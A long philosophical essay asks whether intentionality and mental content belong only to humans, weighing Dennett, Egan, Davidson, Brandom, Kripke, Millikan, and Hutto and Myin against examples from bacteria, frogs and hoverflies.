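Biologists call the chemical tags on *E. coli*'s receptors a memory, but people talked about one another's memories long before anyone had seen a bacterium. Words such as "signal" and "mistake" have a similar history. It is therefore tempting to say that intentionality is of human origin and that we merely project it onto other things. This could mean at least three things:

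- People formed the concept of intentionality by thinking about human beings.
- A state has content only if people assign content to it.
- Content first arose in human practices, such as speaking a language and correcting one another's mistakes.

The claim about the concept could be true even if bacteria had states with content billions of years before there were people. If content exists only where people assign it, nothing was about anything before there were people. If content arose in human practices, it is real but recent, and we have to ask what language and shared norms contribute to it.

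### Starting from humans and starting from biology

In 2006 Pamela Lyon contrasted two ways of studying cognition. Researchers who take an anthropogenic approach start with abilities that people plainly have, such as reasoning and planning, and ask which other things have similar ones. Those who take a biogenic approach start with what cognition does for living things, such as helping them find food, and work up to humans.

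The choice affects what researchers look for. Episodic memory, for example, is memory of particular events in one's own past. Carrie Figdor points out in *The Journal for the Philosophy of Language, Mind and the Arts* (2023) that if humans set the standard, no animal truly has it without the kind of self-awareness that accompanies human recollection. A biogenic researcher would ask instead how any organism benefits from keeping a trace of its past, and might well begin with bacteria.

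Lyon thought a complete account of cognition needs both approaches. Her distinction concerns where an investigation starts, which doesn't determine what it concludes. Burge takes his standard of perception from a science that mostly studies people, yet he thinks spiders may meet it. Someone who starts with bacteria could also conclude that their states have no content.

When we start from ourselves, we risk misreading other animals. In *Extending the Concept of Cognition and Meta-Theoretical Anthropomorphism*, Białek (2023) discusses a photograph of Ham, a chimpanzee, taken before his flight into space. His expression probably showed fear, but people saw a smile and concluded that he was proud of what he was about to do. Białek accepts that humans created the concept of cognition to describe themselves. She argues that this is a reason to study other organisms, because they can surprise us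 into noticing what we had taken for granted.

We correct the mistake about Ham by saying that he was afraid, and fear is another state that people first knew in themselves. So although his case shows that we can misapply a human concept, it also suggests that we can apply one correctly.

### Is it all metaphor?

People say water seeks its own level, but nobody thinks water wants anything. Perhaps "the plant chose to grow towards the light" is no more literal. Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker defend a strict view of this kind, based on Wittgenstein's remark that only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, can we say that it sees or is blind, or is conscious or unconscious.

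Figdor argued in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) that scientists can apply psychological terms literally to plants, bacteria and even neurons. One of her reasons is that the same mathematical models fit very different organisms. Psychologists model a person's choice as noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold, which helps explain why harder choices take longer. Researchers have also fitted such models to fruit flies. If the models describe the same process in people and flies, "decide" might refer to that process in both.

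In 2023 Figdor added a comparison with vision. A species can have vision without having human vision, and its members go blind when they lose their own kind of sight. Nobody thinks that a hawk sees only metaphorically. She describes human cognition as the scheme we started with, and mentions alternatives that define cognitive abilities without reference to humans. One such definition says that memory is a change in a system's internal structure that results from experience and alters how the system later responds to particular stimuli. The tags on *E. coli*'s receptors seem to count as memory under this definition.

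But a word can be used literally without referring to the same property as in its original use. A river literally has a mouth, for example, but it is a different kind of thing from an animal's mouth. Figdor therefore needs to show that the wider definition captures what matters about memory in people, and she leaves open how the different schemes will fit together. We also can't determine from a model of decision times what a fly's state is about, or whether it is about anything. Her argument removes a reason for treating all such descriptions as metaphors, but we still have to examine each one.

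### From the origin of a concept to its extension

Even if people formed the concept of intentionality by thinking about themselves, it could still apply to other things. People first judged temperature by touch, but the centre of the sun, which nobody can touch, has a temperature of about 15 million degrees. We have also learned to correct our sense of touch, since a metal railing feels colder than a wooden gate even when both are at 5 degrees. People learned the word "water" from rivers and rain, but it also applies to ice in comets, and it doesn't apply to every clear liquid on Earth. What the word applies to depends on what the original samples had in common, not on where people found them.

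Researchers have also taken concepts from the study of other animals and applied them to humans. Białek discusses Bence Nanay's proposal that we should sometimes attribute to humans the mental states that researchers find in other animals. One example is the psychologist Edward Tolman's discovery of internal representations in rats. Nobody concludes from it that only rats literally have such representations and that we merely extend the notion to humans.

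Some concepts really do apply only to humans. Two swans that stay together for life are not literally married, because marriage consists partly in laws or customs that recognise it. Someone who thinks intentionality is more like marriage than like temperature could argue as follows:

1. People formed the concept of intentionality on the human case.
2. What makes a human state intentional is something that only humans have.
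3. Therefore only humans have intentional states.

Whether the argument succeeds depends on its second premise, not on the history of the concept. Wittgenstein's remark doesn't establish that premise, because it allows for whatever *behaves like* a living human being. A dog that yelps and limps after stepping on a thorn surely does so in the relevant way. His remark therefore supports a restrictive account but not the human-only view.

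### Dennett's intentional stance

The claim that people assign all content has more force, because it concerns content itself and not just our concept of it. Its defenders can appeal to Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do:

- From the physical stance, we use the state of its circuits and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables, so we usually keep it for breakdowns: nothing will happen, because the machine isn't plugged in.
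- From the design stance, we follow the steps of its program and assume that every part does its job.
- From the intentional stance, we assume that it has information about the board and the goal of winning, and we work out the most rational move.

Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent's best hope was to treat the machine rather like a human player. Dennett calls something an intentional system if we can predict and explain its behaviour in this way. He adds that calling something an intentional system does not mean that it *really* has beliefs and desires. Our predictions will be the same whether we call what we ascribe to the computer "beliefs" or "information".

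We take the same stance towards animals. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without knowing anything about its training. Dennett also imagines creatures as unlike us as possible, living on a distant planet. If natural selection has shaped them, we can find out what they need and what threatens them, and then predict what they will do. He calls this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because we credit the creatures with rationality, perception and action but not with human tastes or feelings.

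An obvious worry is that the intentional stance is too easy to adopt. In *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, Veit (2022) repeats Haugeland's example of a mousetrap, which we could say wants to kill a mouse, believes that snapping will kill it and believes that a mouse is within reach. Dennett's 1971 paper suggests the reply that the stance is useful when the other stances are impractical, so we don't need it for a mousetrap, whose workings anyone can see. But this seems to make belief depend on the observer's limitations. A being that could calculate the path of every atom would have no use for the intentional stance, even towards us.

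Dennett's answer, developed in "Real Patterns" (1991), is that such a being would miss patterns that are really there. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a simple rule determines each square's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. A small group of squares called a glider reproduces its shape one square further along a diagonal every four steps. To find out where a glider will be after 400 steps on a grid of a million squares, we could apply the rule 400 million times, or we could predict that it will have moved 100 squares diagonally if nothing gets in its way. Dennett thinks that beliefs are patterns in behaviour that offer a similar short cut. He allows that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, and that there might be no further fact about which of them is right.

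On this version of the view, people don't create content by taking the stance. In a 1987 passage that Veit quotes, Dennett wrote that to be a true believer is simply to be a system whose behaviour is "reliably predictable" from that stance. A mouse on an island that nobody has visited is just as predictable as one in a laboratory.

### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan comes closer to saying that people assign content. Her view is partly a response to naturalistic theories' failure to make content precise enough. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, she noted that the relations these theories use link a mental state to undetached parts of cows as well as to cows, so they don't establish that the state means "cow".

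Her latest statement is her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), which she summarises in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. She claims there that calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between the state and what it represents, that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that people always attribute content for some practical purpose. She calls a statement about content a gloss, meaning an informal description that theorists add to an explanation that is complete without it.

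One of her examples is the way the visual system finds edges. We can work through a simplified version with numbers:

1. Six neighbouring points in an image have light intensities of 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50.
2. For each of the middle four points, the system adds the intensities on either side and subtracts twice the point's own intensity. The results are 0, 40, −40 and 0. The switch from positive to negative marks the place where the light changes sharply. (In the theory Egan uses, which comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, the system also smooths the image to remove noise.)
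3. In the animal's normal surroundings, sharp changes in light usually occur at the edges of objects, so this calculation helps the animal to find objects.
4. The theorist says that the resulting state represents an edge.

Only the last step is a gloss about the outside world. The calculation describes how the cells affect one another, and the fact about the surroundings explains why the calculation is useful to the animal. Egan says the cells' states represent numbers, which she calls their mathematical content, but she sees little point in asking whether they *really* represent them. Similarly, we can describe a stone's temperature as 20 degrees without supposing the stone has any interesting relationship with the number 20.

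Now suppose a sharp shadow falls across a smooth lawn and produces the same six intensities. The animal's visual system has made a mistake if we say that the state represents the edge of an object, but not if we say that it represents a sharp change in light. The cells and the lawn are the same on either description. Egan thinks we prefer to talk about edges because we set out to explain how animals see the objects around them, and we think of seeing as something that can go wrong.

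She treats the frog's prey signal similarly. In reply to a comment on her summary, she says that a theorist may read the signal as "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether the theorist wants to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or how its prey-catching mechanism works.

Neander had already objected to this kind of argument in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*. An ecologist may need the concept of prey to describe what a toad eats, but the toad doesn't need it. As with the frog, Neander gives priority to explaining the animal's own abilities, which is persuasive. This removes some of the choice that Egan finds, though perhaps not all of it. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, adds that even if we can't say exactly what the toad's neurons represent, they may still represent something.

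Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, raise a different problem. Egan believes that the physical states that carry content, which philosophers call vehicles, are real even though their content is a gloss. But a brain contains many signals, and researchers don't know in advance whether to look at how often one cell fires, when it fires or what a population of cells is doing. They find the vehicles by looking for activity that varies with something they think it might represent, such as the appearance of a cue. So they seem to need content to find the vehicles that Egan considers real.

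Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, agrees that theorists need to look for a variable of this kind. She could add that something can help us find a mechanism without being part of the explanation of how it works. A plumber may find a leak by following a damp patch, but the patch doesn't explain why the pipe burst. This is a reasonable defence, though *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues that content is part of the explanation in some areas of neuroscience.

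### Who interprets the interpreters?

Piacente (2022), in *Philosophical Posthumanism and Intentionality*, recalls a story by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in which an ant crawling on sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't intend to draw him, so most people would say that it hasn't made a picture of him. Putnam concluded that representation needs an intention. Piacente points out that we then have to ask where the intention came from.

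If *all* content depends on interpretation, this question has no good answer. Suppose Ann takes the line to be a picture of Churchill. On this view, her thought is about Churchill only because someone, say Ben, interprets it that way. But Ben's interpretation is also about something, so it needs an interpreter too. Either this regress never ends, or someone's thoughts have content that nobody assigned.

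Neander uses this objection against the view that content is only a gloss. On this view, theorists choose a gloss to suit their explanatory aims, but an aim to explain vision is itself about vision. Egan replied that her account describes how cognitive scientists attribute content and is not a theory of its real nature. Read this way, her account avoids the regress but does not support the claim that content exists only where people assign it.

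In her 2025 book, Egan also applies her account to everyday beliefs. According to Orlandi, she holds that when we say that Ann believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out some complex of causes in Ann, much as we use a number to pick out a temperature. Orlandi asks why that sentence should pick out the causes of Ann's reaching for an umbrella rather than, say, the causes of uncontrollable laughter. A realist can answer that something in Ann represents the rain. The regress also becomes harder to avoid, because the content of the theorists' aims could now be treated as a gloss too. Egan could say that any description of a mind is a further causal process, which someone else could describe but doesn't have to. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain what makes any of these processes a *description*.

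Dennett is in a better position, because if having beliefs means being predictable in a certain way, nobody has to make the predictions and the series of interpreters never begins. However, his account still mentions a strategy of ascribing beliefs and desires, so it would not have satisfied Chisholm as a definition. We could try to remove the circularity by describing the pattern without mentioning any observer, perhaps as behaviour that suits the creature's needs and surroundings. Dennett's story about the distant planet already relies on natural selection in this way, and it leads back towards the theories of Millikan and Papineau.

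Neither Dennett's view nor Egan's favours humans if we apply it consistently. For Dennett, people are intentional systems for the same reason as mice and chess computers, and he wrote in 2009 that there is no principled threshold between literal cases and merely "as if" ones. For Egan, the states of a human visual system have no more content of their own than those of a toad. Either view would limit intentionality to humans only if we made an exception for ourselves, treating human content as real and all other content as an interpreter's gloss.

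Neander considers a more moderate position, that content is only a gloss when we are talking about parts of the brain, but whole people really do think about things. She replies that this would still leave us without an account of how people do so. Distinguishing whole creatures from parts of their brains also wouldn't restrict intentionality to humans, since a dog that wants its dinner is a whole animal too.

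### Doing without content

Eliminativists about content go further and deny that any state has content. Veit distinguishes two versions. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland deny that people have beliefs and desires as we ordinarily understand them, but this need not imply that sentences in a public language lack content. Global eliminativists deny that anything has content, including thoughts, road signs and the sentences people use to defend eliminativism.

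Veit argues that decades of failed attempts to naturalise content should make eliminativism the default. He thinks neuroscientists could carry on much as before, because they typically use "representation" loosely, for states that correlate with things or resemble them. He also cites the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who suggests that the brain may store information as maps do, without anything like sentences. But this suggestion isn't enough to support eliminativism, because maps can be wrong, and if a rat's internal map can be wrong too, that is the kind of error theories of content are meant to explain.

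Stich and Laurence's point that pigs exist without a watertight definition also weakens the argument from failure. Egan says that eliminativists are right in one sense, because a fully naturalistic explanation eventually leaves content out. In *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Chirimuuta replies that scientists who look only for causal relations can't claim to have *discovered* that there are no intentional ones. In *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan denies that we have to choose between the scientific picture of the mind and the everyday one.

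Rosenberg holds that our apparent thoughts about things are an illusion that comes from language. Veit compares this illusion to the one a ventriloquist creates with a puppet. We know that the puppet has no thoughts, but we can't help feeling that it does. The comparison is a good warning about how readily we attribute thoughts to other things. But in an illusion, things seem to be a way that they are not, which sounds very much like misrepresentation. A global eliminativist must therefore explain what an illusion is without saying that anything seems to anyone to be the case. Unless someone manages this, we have better reason to believe that people think about things than to believe any argument that they don't.

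Global eliminativism doesn't support the view that only humans have intentionality, since it leaves humans with no more content than thermostats. The Churchlands' more limited version might seem more useful, because someone could deny that brain states have content in any animal, including humans, and hold that content belongs to public language instead. Humans would then be special because they speak, but only if language can have content without deriving it from speakers' thoughts.

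## Does content begin with human language and shared norms?

Dretske, Millikan and most other naturalists explain thought first and then language. Other philosophers reverse this order and hold that nothing has beliefs, or states that can be true or false in the full sense, until it can talk with others and answer to shared standards. As far as anyone knows, only humans do this, so these philosophers offer the best support for the human-only view. Their arguments don't depend on human biology, however, so a Martian who could argue with us would also meet their conditions.

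### Malcolm's dog

Donald Davidson defended this view in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). Both papers discuss the philosopher Norman Malcolm's example of a dog chasing another animal, which is a squirrel in the first paper and a cat in the second. The cat runs towards an oak, but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought that people watching would almost surely be right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

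This looks like a false belief in an animal without language, but Davidson asks exactly what the dog believes. The oak is also the oldest tree nearby, so does the dog believe that the cat has climbed the oldest tree nearby? It is hard to know what would count as an answer. Reports of belief normally pass Chisholm's third test, since swapping one term for another that refers to the same thing can make a true report false. If we can't say which swaps would make a report about the dog false, it is unclear whether we are reporting a belief.

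We might say only that the dog thinks, of that particular oak, that the cat went up it. Davidson replies that the dog must still think of the oak in some way. To think of it as a tree, he argues, the dog would need many general beliefs, for example that trees grow, need water, have leaves or needles, and burn. There is no fixed list, but a creature with none of these beliefs would give us no reason to say it was thinking about *trees*. Beliefs are also logically connected. Davidson concludes that nobody can have just one belief, because a belief gets its content from its place in a large network.

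Davidson thought this suggested only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". Even that may be too strong. As Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers*, beliefs and sentences might share some feature, such as having a definite content, but this wouldn't show that only speakers can have beliefs. Fodor, for instance, thought that a creature could have a language-like system of internal symbols without being able to speak. The dog could also have a small network of its own, connecting cats with chasing, climbing and places out of reach. It would then have concepts, but they would differ from ours, which would make its belief hard to put into English.

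Davidson also considered the obvious objection that we successfully explain what dogs do by their beliefs and desires, and have no practical alternative. He compared this with a person who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and concludes that one wants to destroy an aeroplane. The person may have no better explanation, but he is wrong. The missile moves as it does because its designers had that desire. Davidson admitted that many animals behave much more like people than missiles do, and that we often have no better explanation of their behaviour. The missile example therefore shows that a useful explanation can be false, but not that our explanation of dogs' behaviour is false. Davidson still needed to find something that thought requires and only language can supply.

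### Does a believer need the concept of belief?

Davidson's candidate was the concept of belief itself. Roskies reconstructs his main argument as follows, where "propositional attitudes" are states such as believing, wanting or hoping that something is so:

1. A creature with propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has language.
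4. Therefore, a creature with propositional attitudes has language.

Davidson supported the second premise with an example about surprise. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties it and finds none. A loud noise could startle him even if he had no beliefs, but to be surprised, Davidson argued, he has to notice that his belief was false, and this is a belief about a belief. Davidson thought no creature could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind.

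The third premise depends on a connection between belief and truth. To have the concept of belief, a creature must understand that beliefs can be wrong, so it must have the idea of a world that doesn't depend on what it thinks. People who talk to each other have this idea, because they can't disagree about a coin unless each takes the other to be talking about the same coin. To complete the argument, Davidson had to show that a creature could get this idea only by talking to others, but he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

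Davidson offered an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground can tell an object's direction but often not its distance. Someone who can move can look at the object from a second position and work out where the two lines of sight meet. Davidson suggested that two speakers who respond to the same object, and to each other, give each other a second position of this kind.

He also used this idea, which he called triangulation, to explain why thoughts are about distant things. Suppose a learner points at a bird and asks what it is, and her teacher answers, "A cormorant." Different light reaches each person's eyes, but the bird is the common cause of their responses, so the word is about the bird. This is an elegant solution to the problem of distal content. But two wolves closing in on an elk from opposite sides also respond to a common cause, and they don't need to speak. Roskies argues more generally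 that triangulation seems to require interaction, not language. She adds that people can triangulate with someone only if they already take that person to be part of the outside world, so triangulation can't be what first gives them the idea of such a world.

The third premise is therefore the weakest. Making the concept of belief demanding enough to plainly require language would strengthen this premise, but it would make the second implausible. For example, psychologists often test whether a child understands that someone else has a false belief, and on the traditional view children pass at about age four. If having beliefs required this ability, two-year-olds would have no beliefs or desires, yet Roskies notes that they say things like "I want the green monkey!" On the least demanding reading, having the concept of belief only means understanding that things may not be as one thinks they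 are. This makes the second premise more plausible, but the third then conflicts with evidence that infants can be surprised before they can talk. Roskies concludes that no single reading makes both premises true.

The second premise is doubtful even on the weakest reading. If the man expects a coin in his left pocket, finds none and tries his right pocket, he has corrected a mistake about the coin, but he need not have thought about his beliefs. *Animal Belief* (2000) rejects Davidson's argument but tries to defend his conclusion in a similar way. It claims that a believer must be able to distinguish a change in its beliefs from a change in the world, which requires thinking about what would have been so in other circumstances, and therefore requires language. A dog that returned to an empty bowl would have to distinguish "somebody has taken the food" from "there was never any food". A dog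 may not be able to do this, but it may still have been wrong about what was in the bowl.

Davidson discusses one case that seems to count against his view. Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and never meets another creature. Arthur heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and tries to hammer it flat, but it won't yield. He tries again, paces about and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agreed that *if* Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and can reflect on them. But Arthur has no language, so by Davidson's third premise he can't be surprised. Anyone watching Arthur would seem to have little reason to accept this unless they already accepted the premise.

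### The parrot that says "red"

The philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom based their case on what people do when they make a claim. According to Wanderer's *Parrots*, Brandom has often introduced his views by asking how a person who reports that something is red differs from a parrot that reliably squawks "that's red" at red things. Brandom's *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation* describes what they share as a "reliable differential responsive disposition". Both respond to red things in one way and to other things in another, and thermostats have similar dispositions.

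Brandom argues that the parrot doesn't understand its response, and he regards understanding as a practical skill. Someone who understands "red" knows that a scarlet thing is red, that a red thing is coloured and that it isn't green all over. When she says that a traffic light is red, she makes a commitment. Others can expect her to stop, ask how she knows and object if she then says it is green. On this view, a claim has content because it plays a part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. The parrot can say "that's red" and then "that's green" without contradicting itself, because it has not committed itself to anything.

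This suggests an answer to the disjunction problem that doesn't appeal to natural selection. When Karl says that the fox is a dog, he commits himself to its being the kind of animal that barks and might fetch a stick. The fox isn't that kind of animal, so he is wrong even if he is disposed to say "dog" whenever he sees a fox in bad light.

To reach the human-only view from here, one could argue as follows:

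1. A state has content only if it can be a reason for other states and can itself need reasons.
2. It can be a reason only if there is a difference between inferring correctly and just passing from one state to another.
3. This difference exists only where creatures hold one another responsible for what they say.
4. Only speakers hold one another responsible in this way.
5. Therefore, only speakers have states with content.

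Brandom (2018) is himself more cautious about the first premise. He says that a role in reasoning is what gives something meaning in the sense that matters for "sapience", which he contrasts with the sentience we share with many animals. An animal's perceptions could still have content in some other sense. The parrot example doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the parrot's utterance rather than its perception. The parrot may say "that's red" only because it has learned that the noise gets it a nut. But its perception of a ripe fruit guides where it flies and what it eats, so if any of its states can be accurate or inaccurate, that perception can.

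The third premise is also open to doubt. Gauker (2026) objects that Sellars neither explains clearly what the moves in thinking are nor gives a basis for evaluating them. Because Sellars modelled thought on talking to oneself, he also neglected basic communication between people. Gauker thinks such communication can rest on thinking in images, and that talk of meaning regulates how people speak. If he is right, the norms of meaning depend on an earlier kind of thinking, not the other way round.

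In 1990 John Haugeland made the social view more explicit by describing a position on which original intentionality is a social institution that communities maintain by getting their members to conform. Veit notes that, on this position, neither animals nor humans who grow up without a society have original intentionality.

Haugeland later argued that biology can't explain one important kind of mistake. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, describe his example. A species of bird eats butterflies, and most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds have evolved a mechanism that detects yellow and stops them from attacking. An unusual pattern of red and green stripes also sets it off, although butterflies with this pattern are generally edible. Haugeland claimed that we can't say that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow. One bird can malfunction by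 comparison with the rest of its species, but here every healthy bird does the same thing, and nothing singles out yellow as what the mechanism is meant to detect.

People are different, according to Haugeland, because they are committed to objects behaving consistently. If a wing looks yellow, they expect a colour-measuring instrument and a chemical analysis to agree. If the results conflict, they conclude that something has gone wrong and try to find out what. Mann and Pain reply that Haugeland hasn't ruled out that this commitment itself consists in functions, since learning and cultural evolution can produce functions just as natural selection can.

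The example is also less troublesome for Millikan than it seems. The birds benefited from avoiding poison, so on her theory their signal means something like "poisonous", not "yellow". The striped butterflies are generally edible, so the whole bird species is usually wrong about them. Haugeland is right that the birds can't discover this, and his account explains well what scientists can do that birds can't. But a creature can be wrong without being able to find out that it is.

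### Plus or quus?

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented a puzzle that seems to show that nobody can mean anything on their own. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic now asks how you know that this answer fits what you have always meant by "plus". Perhaps you meant a different function, "quus":

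*x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57*

*x quus y = 5, otherwise*

Every sum you have worked out, such as 20 + 30 = 50, fits both plus and quus. If you meant quus, the right answer to the new question is 5. Nobody thinks you meant quus, but Kripke asks what fact about you makes it false that you did.

Your past answers can't determine whether you meant plus or quus, because the sceptic designed quus to fit them. A method you learned can't determine it either. Suppose you learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, as a procedure that gives 5 whenever one of the heaps contained 57 or more.

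A more promising idea is that you were disposed to say 125 and not 5, even before anyone asked. Kripke objected that some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to give their sum. He also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose a boy always forgets to carry, so he gives 115 as the answer to 68 + 57. If his dispositions determine what he means, he means some other function by "plus" and his answer is correct. This is the disjunction problem again, with numbers in place of dogs and foxes. What someone means determines what he should say, even when he is disposed to say something else.

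On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepted that no fact about an individual considered alone settles what that person means by a word. We say that a child means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't. This suggests that following a rule, and therefore having any definite content, requires a community.

But the community has also given only finitely many answers, and there are sums no one will ever do, so a sceptic can ask whether we all mean plus or a version of quus that differs from plus only for those sums. Without claiming to answer this, Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up looking for a fact that settles what anyone means and describes when people are justified in *saying* that someone means plus. If that is the right response, humans lack the determinate content that the human-only view attributes to them. If there is such a fact,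 we need to know why it must involve a community.

Millikan thinks that there is such a fact, and in a paper of 1990 she used hoverflies to show what it might be like. A male hoverfly hovers in one place until a female passes and then darts off to intercept her. He doesn't aim at the place where he sees her, because she will have moved on by the time he gets there. Biologists found that his turn depends on where her image is on his eye and how fast it is moving, roughly as follows:

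*turn = position of image − one tenth of its speed + 180°*

The position is in degrees from the centre of his view, and the speed is in degrees per second. If the image is 30 degrees to the right and moving right at 600 degrees per second, he turns 30 − 60 + 180 = 150 degrees to the right.

A deviant rule could be the same except that it requires the male to stay where he is if the image is moving at between 601 and 602 degrees per second. If, by chance, no male has ever seen a female's image move at such a speed, every successful turn in the history of the species fits both rules. According to Millikan, the first rule is the one that explains how these turns helped males reach females, because a male who turns through the angle it specifies will often meet the female. The exception in the deviant rule never helped any fly. So the fly's mechanism has the function of producing turns that fit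 the first rule, and a male who stays still when the speed is 601.5 degrees per second has failed to follow it.

A fly's present dispositions don't change this. Hutto explains in *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* that a device is disposed to do far too many things for its dispositions to show what it is *supposed* to do. Its function depends on what its predecessors did on the occasions, however rare, when they succeeded. A hoverfly with a damaged eye may be disposed to turn the wrong way, but the first rule still applies to it.

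Nobody evolved to calculate 68 + 57, so for human beings Millikan relies on derived functions. People have a general ability to learn rules, which presumably spread because the rules they learned helped them get things done. Someone who puts 6 sheep with 7 and expects 13 succeeds because quantities combine that way. The clause about numbers of 57 and above plays no part in this explanation. If people learned to add in this way, they mean plus, and 5 is the wrong answer to 68 + 57.

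This is a good reply to Kripke, because it identifies facts about a creature's past that go beyond a list of what it did. It assumes that some explanations are better than others whatever anyone thinks of them, but biologists assume this too. The reply doesn't resolve the dispute about the frog, because being food and being small, dark and moving both help to explain how frogs got fed, whereas the exceptions in quus and the deviant fly rule explain no past success. The fly only conforms to its rule and doesn't understand it, but Kripke asked what makes one answer right and another wrong, and the fly's case suggests that this need not depend on understanding or on a community.

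### Directedness without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept much of Millikan's biology but deny that it provides content. They call the difficulty of explaining content in natural terms the Hard Problem of Content. Their argument, as Mann and Pain report it, comes to this:

1. A state with content says that things are a certain way, so it can be true or false, and it represents its object under some description.
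2. Covariation isn't content. Tree rings vary with a tree's age, but they don't say anything about it.
3. Natural selection can give a state that varies with something the function of guiding an animal's responses to it. This is not the function of saying how things are.
4. The states of simple animals have nothing more than covariation and functions of this kind.
5. Therefore, the states of simple animals have no content.

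Hutto and Myin still think that a frog is directed at things in its surroundings, and they call this directedness "Ur-intentionality", from a German prefix meaning original or primitive. A frog is directed at flies because its ancestors lived by catching them, and this history explains why swallowing a pellet instead counts as a failure. Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, quote a passage in which Hutto attributes this directedness to the whole animal and not to any state inside it. The frog can therefore fail without any state inside it being false. Hutto and Myin call the theory "teleosemiotics", meaning teleosemantics without the claim to explain truth and reference.

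Hutto had earlier taken a position closer to Millikan's. In *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* he argued that a state such as a bee's dance can be correct or incorrect without being true or false, and that a state with no correctness conditions would have no content.

Abramova and Villalobos think that even directedness without content is something that observers project onto animals. Responding to some things and not others is supposed to be one sign of directedness, but non-living things do this too. Water mixes with wine and not with oil, and a metal bowl rusts in damp air while keeping its shape. A candle flame seems to qualify even if we add that the system must actively maintain itself. Hutto and Myin can answer that they require a history of selection. Frogs have the visual systems they do because those systems helped earlier frogs catch insects, whereas no part of a flame is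 there because it helped earlier flames keep burning.

O'Brien and Opie (2015), in *Behaviourism Redux*, object that Ur-intentionality is too weak to explain intelligent behaviour. A history of selection can explain why there are animals that avoid traps, but not how one of them avoids a trap today. They argue that to explain this we have to suppose that something inside the animal represents its surroundings, and that those who deny it are repeating the behaviourists' mistake. The charge is not quite fair, since Hutto and Myin can describe what happens in an animal's brain in as much detail as they like, and deny only that any of it has content. But they still have to explain how a rat finds a new way home if nothing in its brain stands for the ground it must cross.

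O'Brien and Opie propose that representation starts with resemblance, not with anything like sentences. The light and dark areas of an X-ray image match differences in the density of bone or tissue, and a doctor can use the image to diagnose a cancer even though it isn't made of statements. O'Brien and Opie think that brain states represent things in a similar way, and that the ability to represent what a sentence expresses came later, perhaps fully only with language. This gives language an important role without making all content depend on it. But a brain state resembles many things, so they still have to explain why it represents one of them and not the others. On Shea's theory, the answer depends on how the animal uses the resemblance.

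### Two demands on a theory of content

Mann and Pain defend Millikan by dividing the first premise of Hutto and Myin's argument into two requirements. The first is that a state with content must be capable of truth or falsity, and the second is that it must represent its object under one description and not another. Mann and Pain argue that Millikan's theory meets the first requirement and doesn't have to meet the second.

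Hutto and Myin treat teleosemantics as the view that content is correlation plus function. Mann and Pain agree that this roughly describes the theories of Dretske and Neander, but deny that it describes Millikan's. Smoke corresponds to fire whether or not anyone uses it. A beaver's splash is *supposed* to correspond to danger, because tail-slapping and diving evolved together. Smoke can mislead a person, but it can't fail in the way the splash can, because it isn't supposed to do anything. For Millikan, the splash's truth condition is simply the state of affairs to which it is supposed to correspond.

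A signal's truth is also different from the proper working of the system that produces it. Suppose a nerve in a frog's eye misfires just as a fly happens to be in the right place, and the frog catches the fly. Although the visual system malfunctioned, the signal was true by luck, and its truth helps to explain why the frog succeeded.

Mann and Pain illustrate the demand about descriptions with a man called Fred. Fred reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died and is mildly interested. Later his grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a well-loved local character, has died, and Fred is upset. He doesn't know that they were the same man. Both beliefs are about one person and are true in the same circumstances, so it seems they must differ in content in some other way. Frege would have said that they present the man differently. Hutto and Myin argue that natural selection can't explain such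 differences, because a frog that ate a fly also ate a small dark thing, and both descriptions fit the history equally well.

Millikan answers that Fred has two mental devices, which she calls "unicepts", for keeping track of the same man. They are like two office folders on the same customer. Information from the newspaper goes into the Twain folder and information from the grocer goes into the Clemens folder, and only the Clemens folder is connected with Fred's affection for his neighbour. The two beliefs have different effects because they belong to different folders, not because they have different contents.

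Mann and Pain point out that one can accept Millikan's basic theory without accepting unicepts. They need only show that a theory of truth conditions is compatible with some good explanation of Fred's behaviour, and they do. The demand also seems out of place for frogs. Fred's case is puzzling because he can think about one man in two ways without realising it, and nobody supposes that a frog thinks about a fly in two ways.

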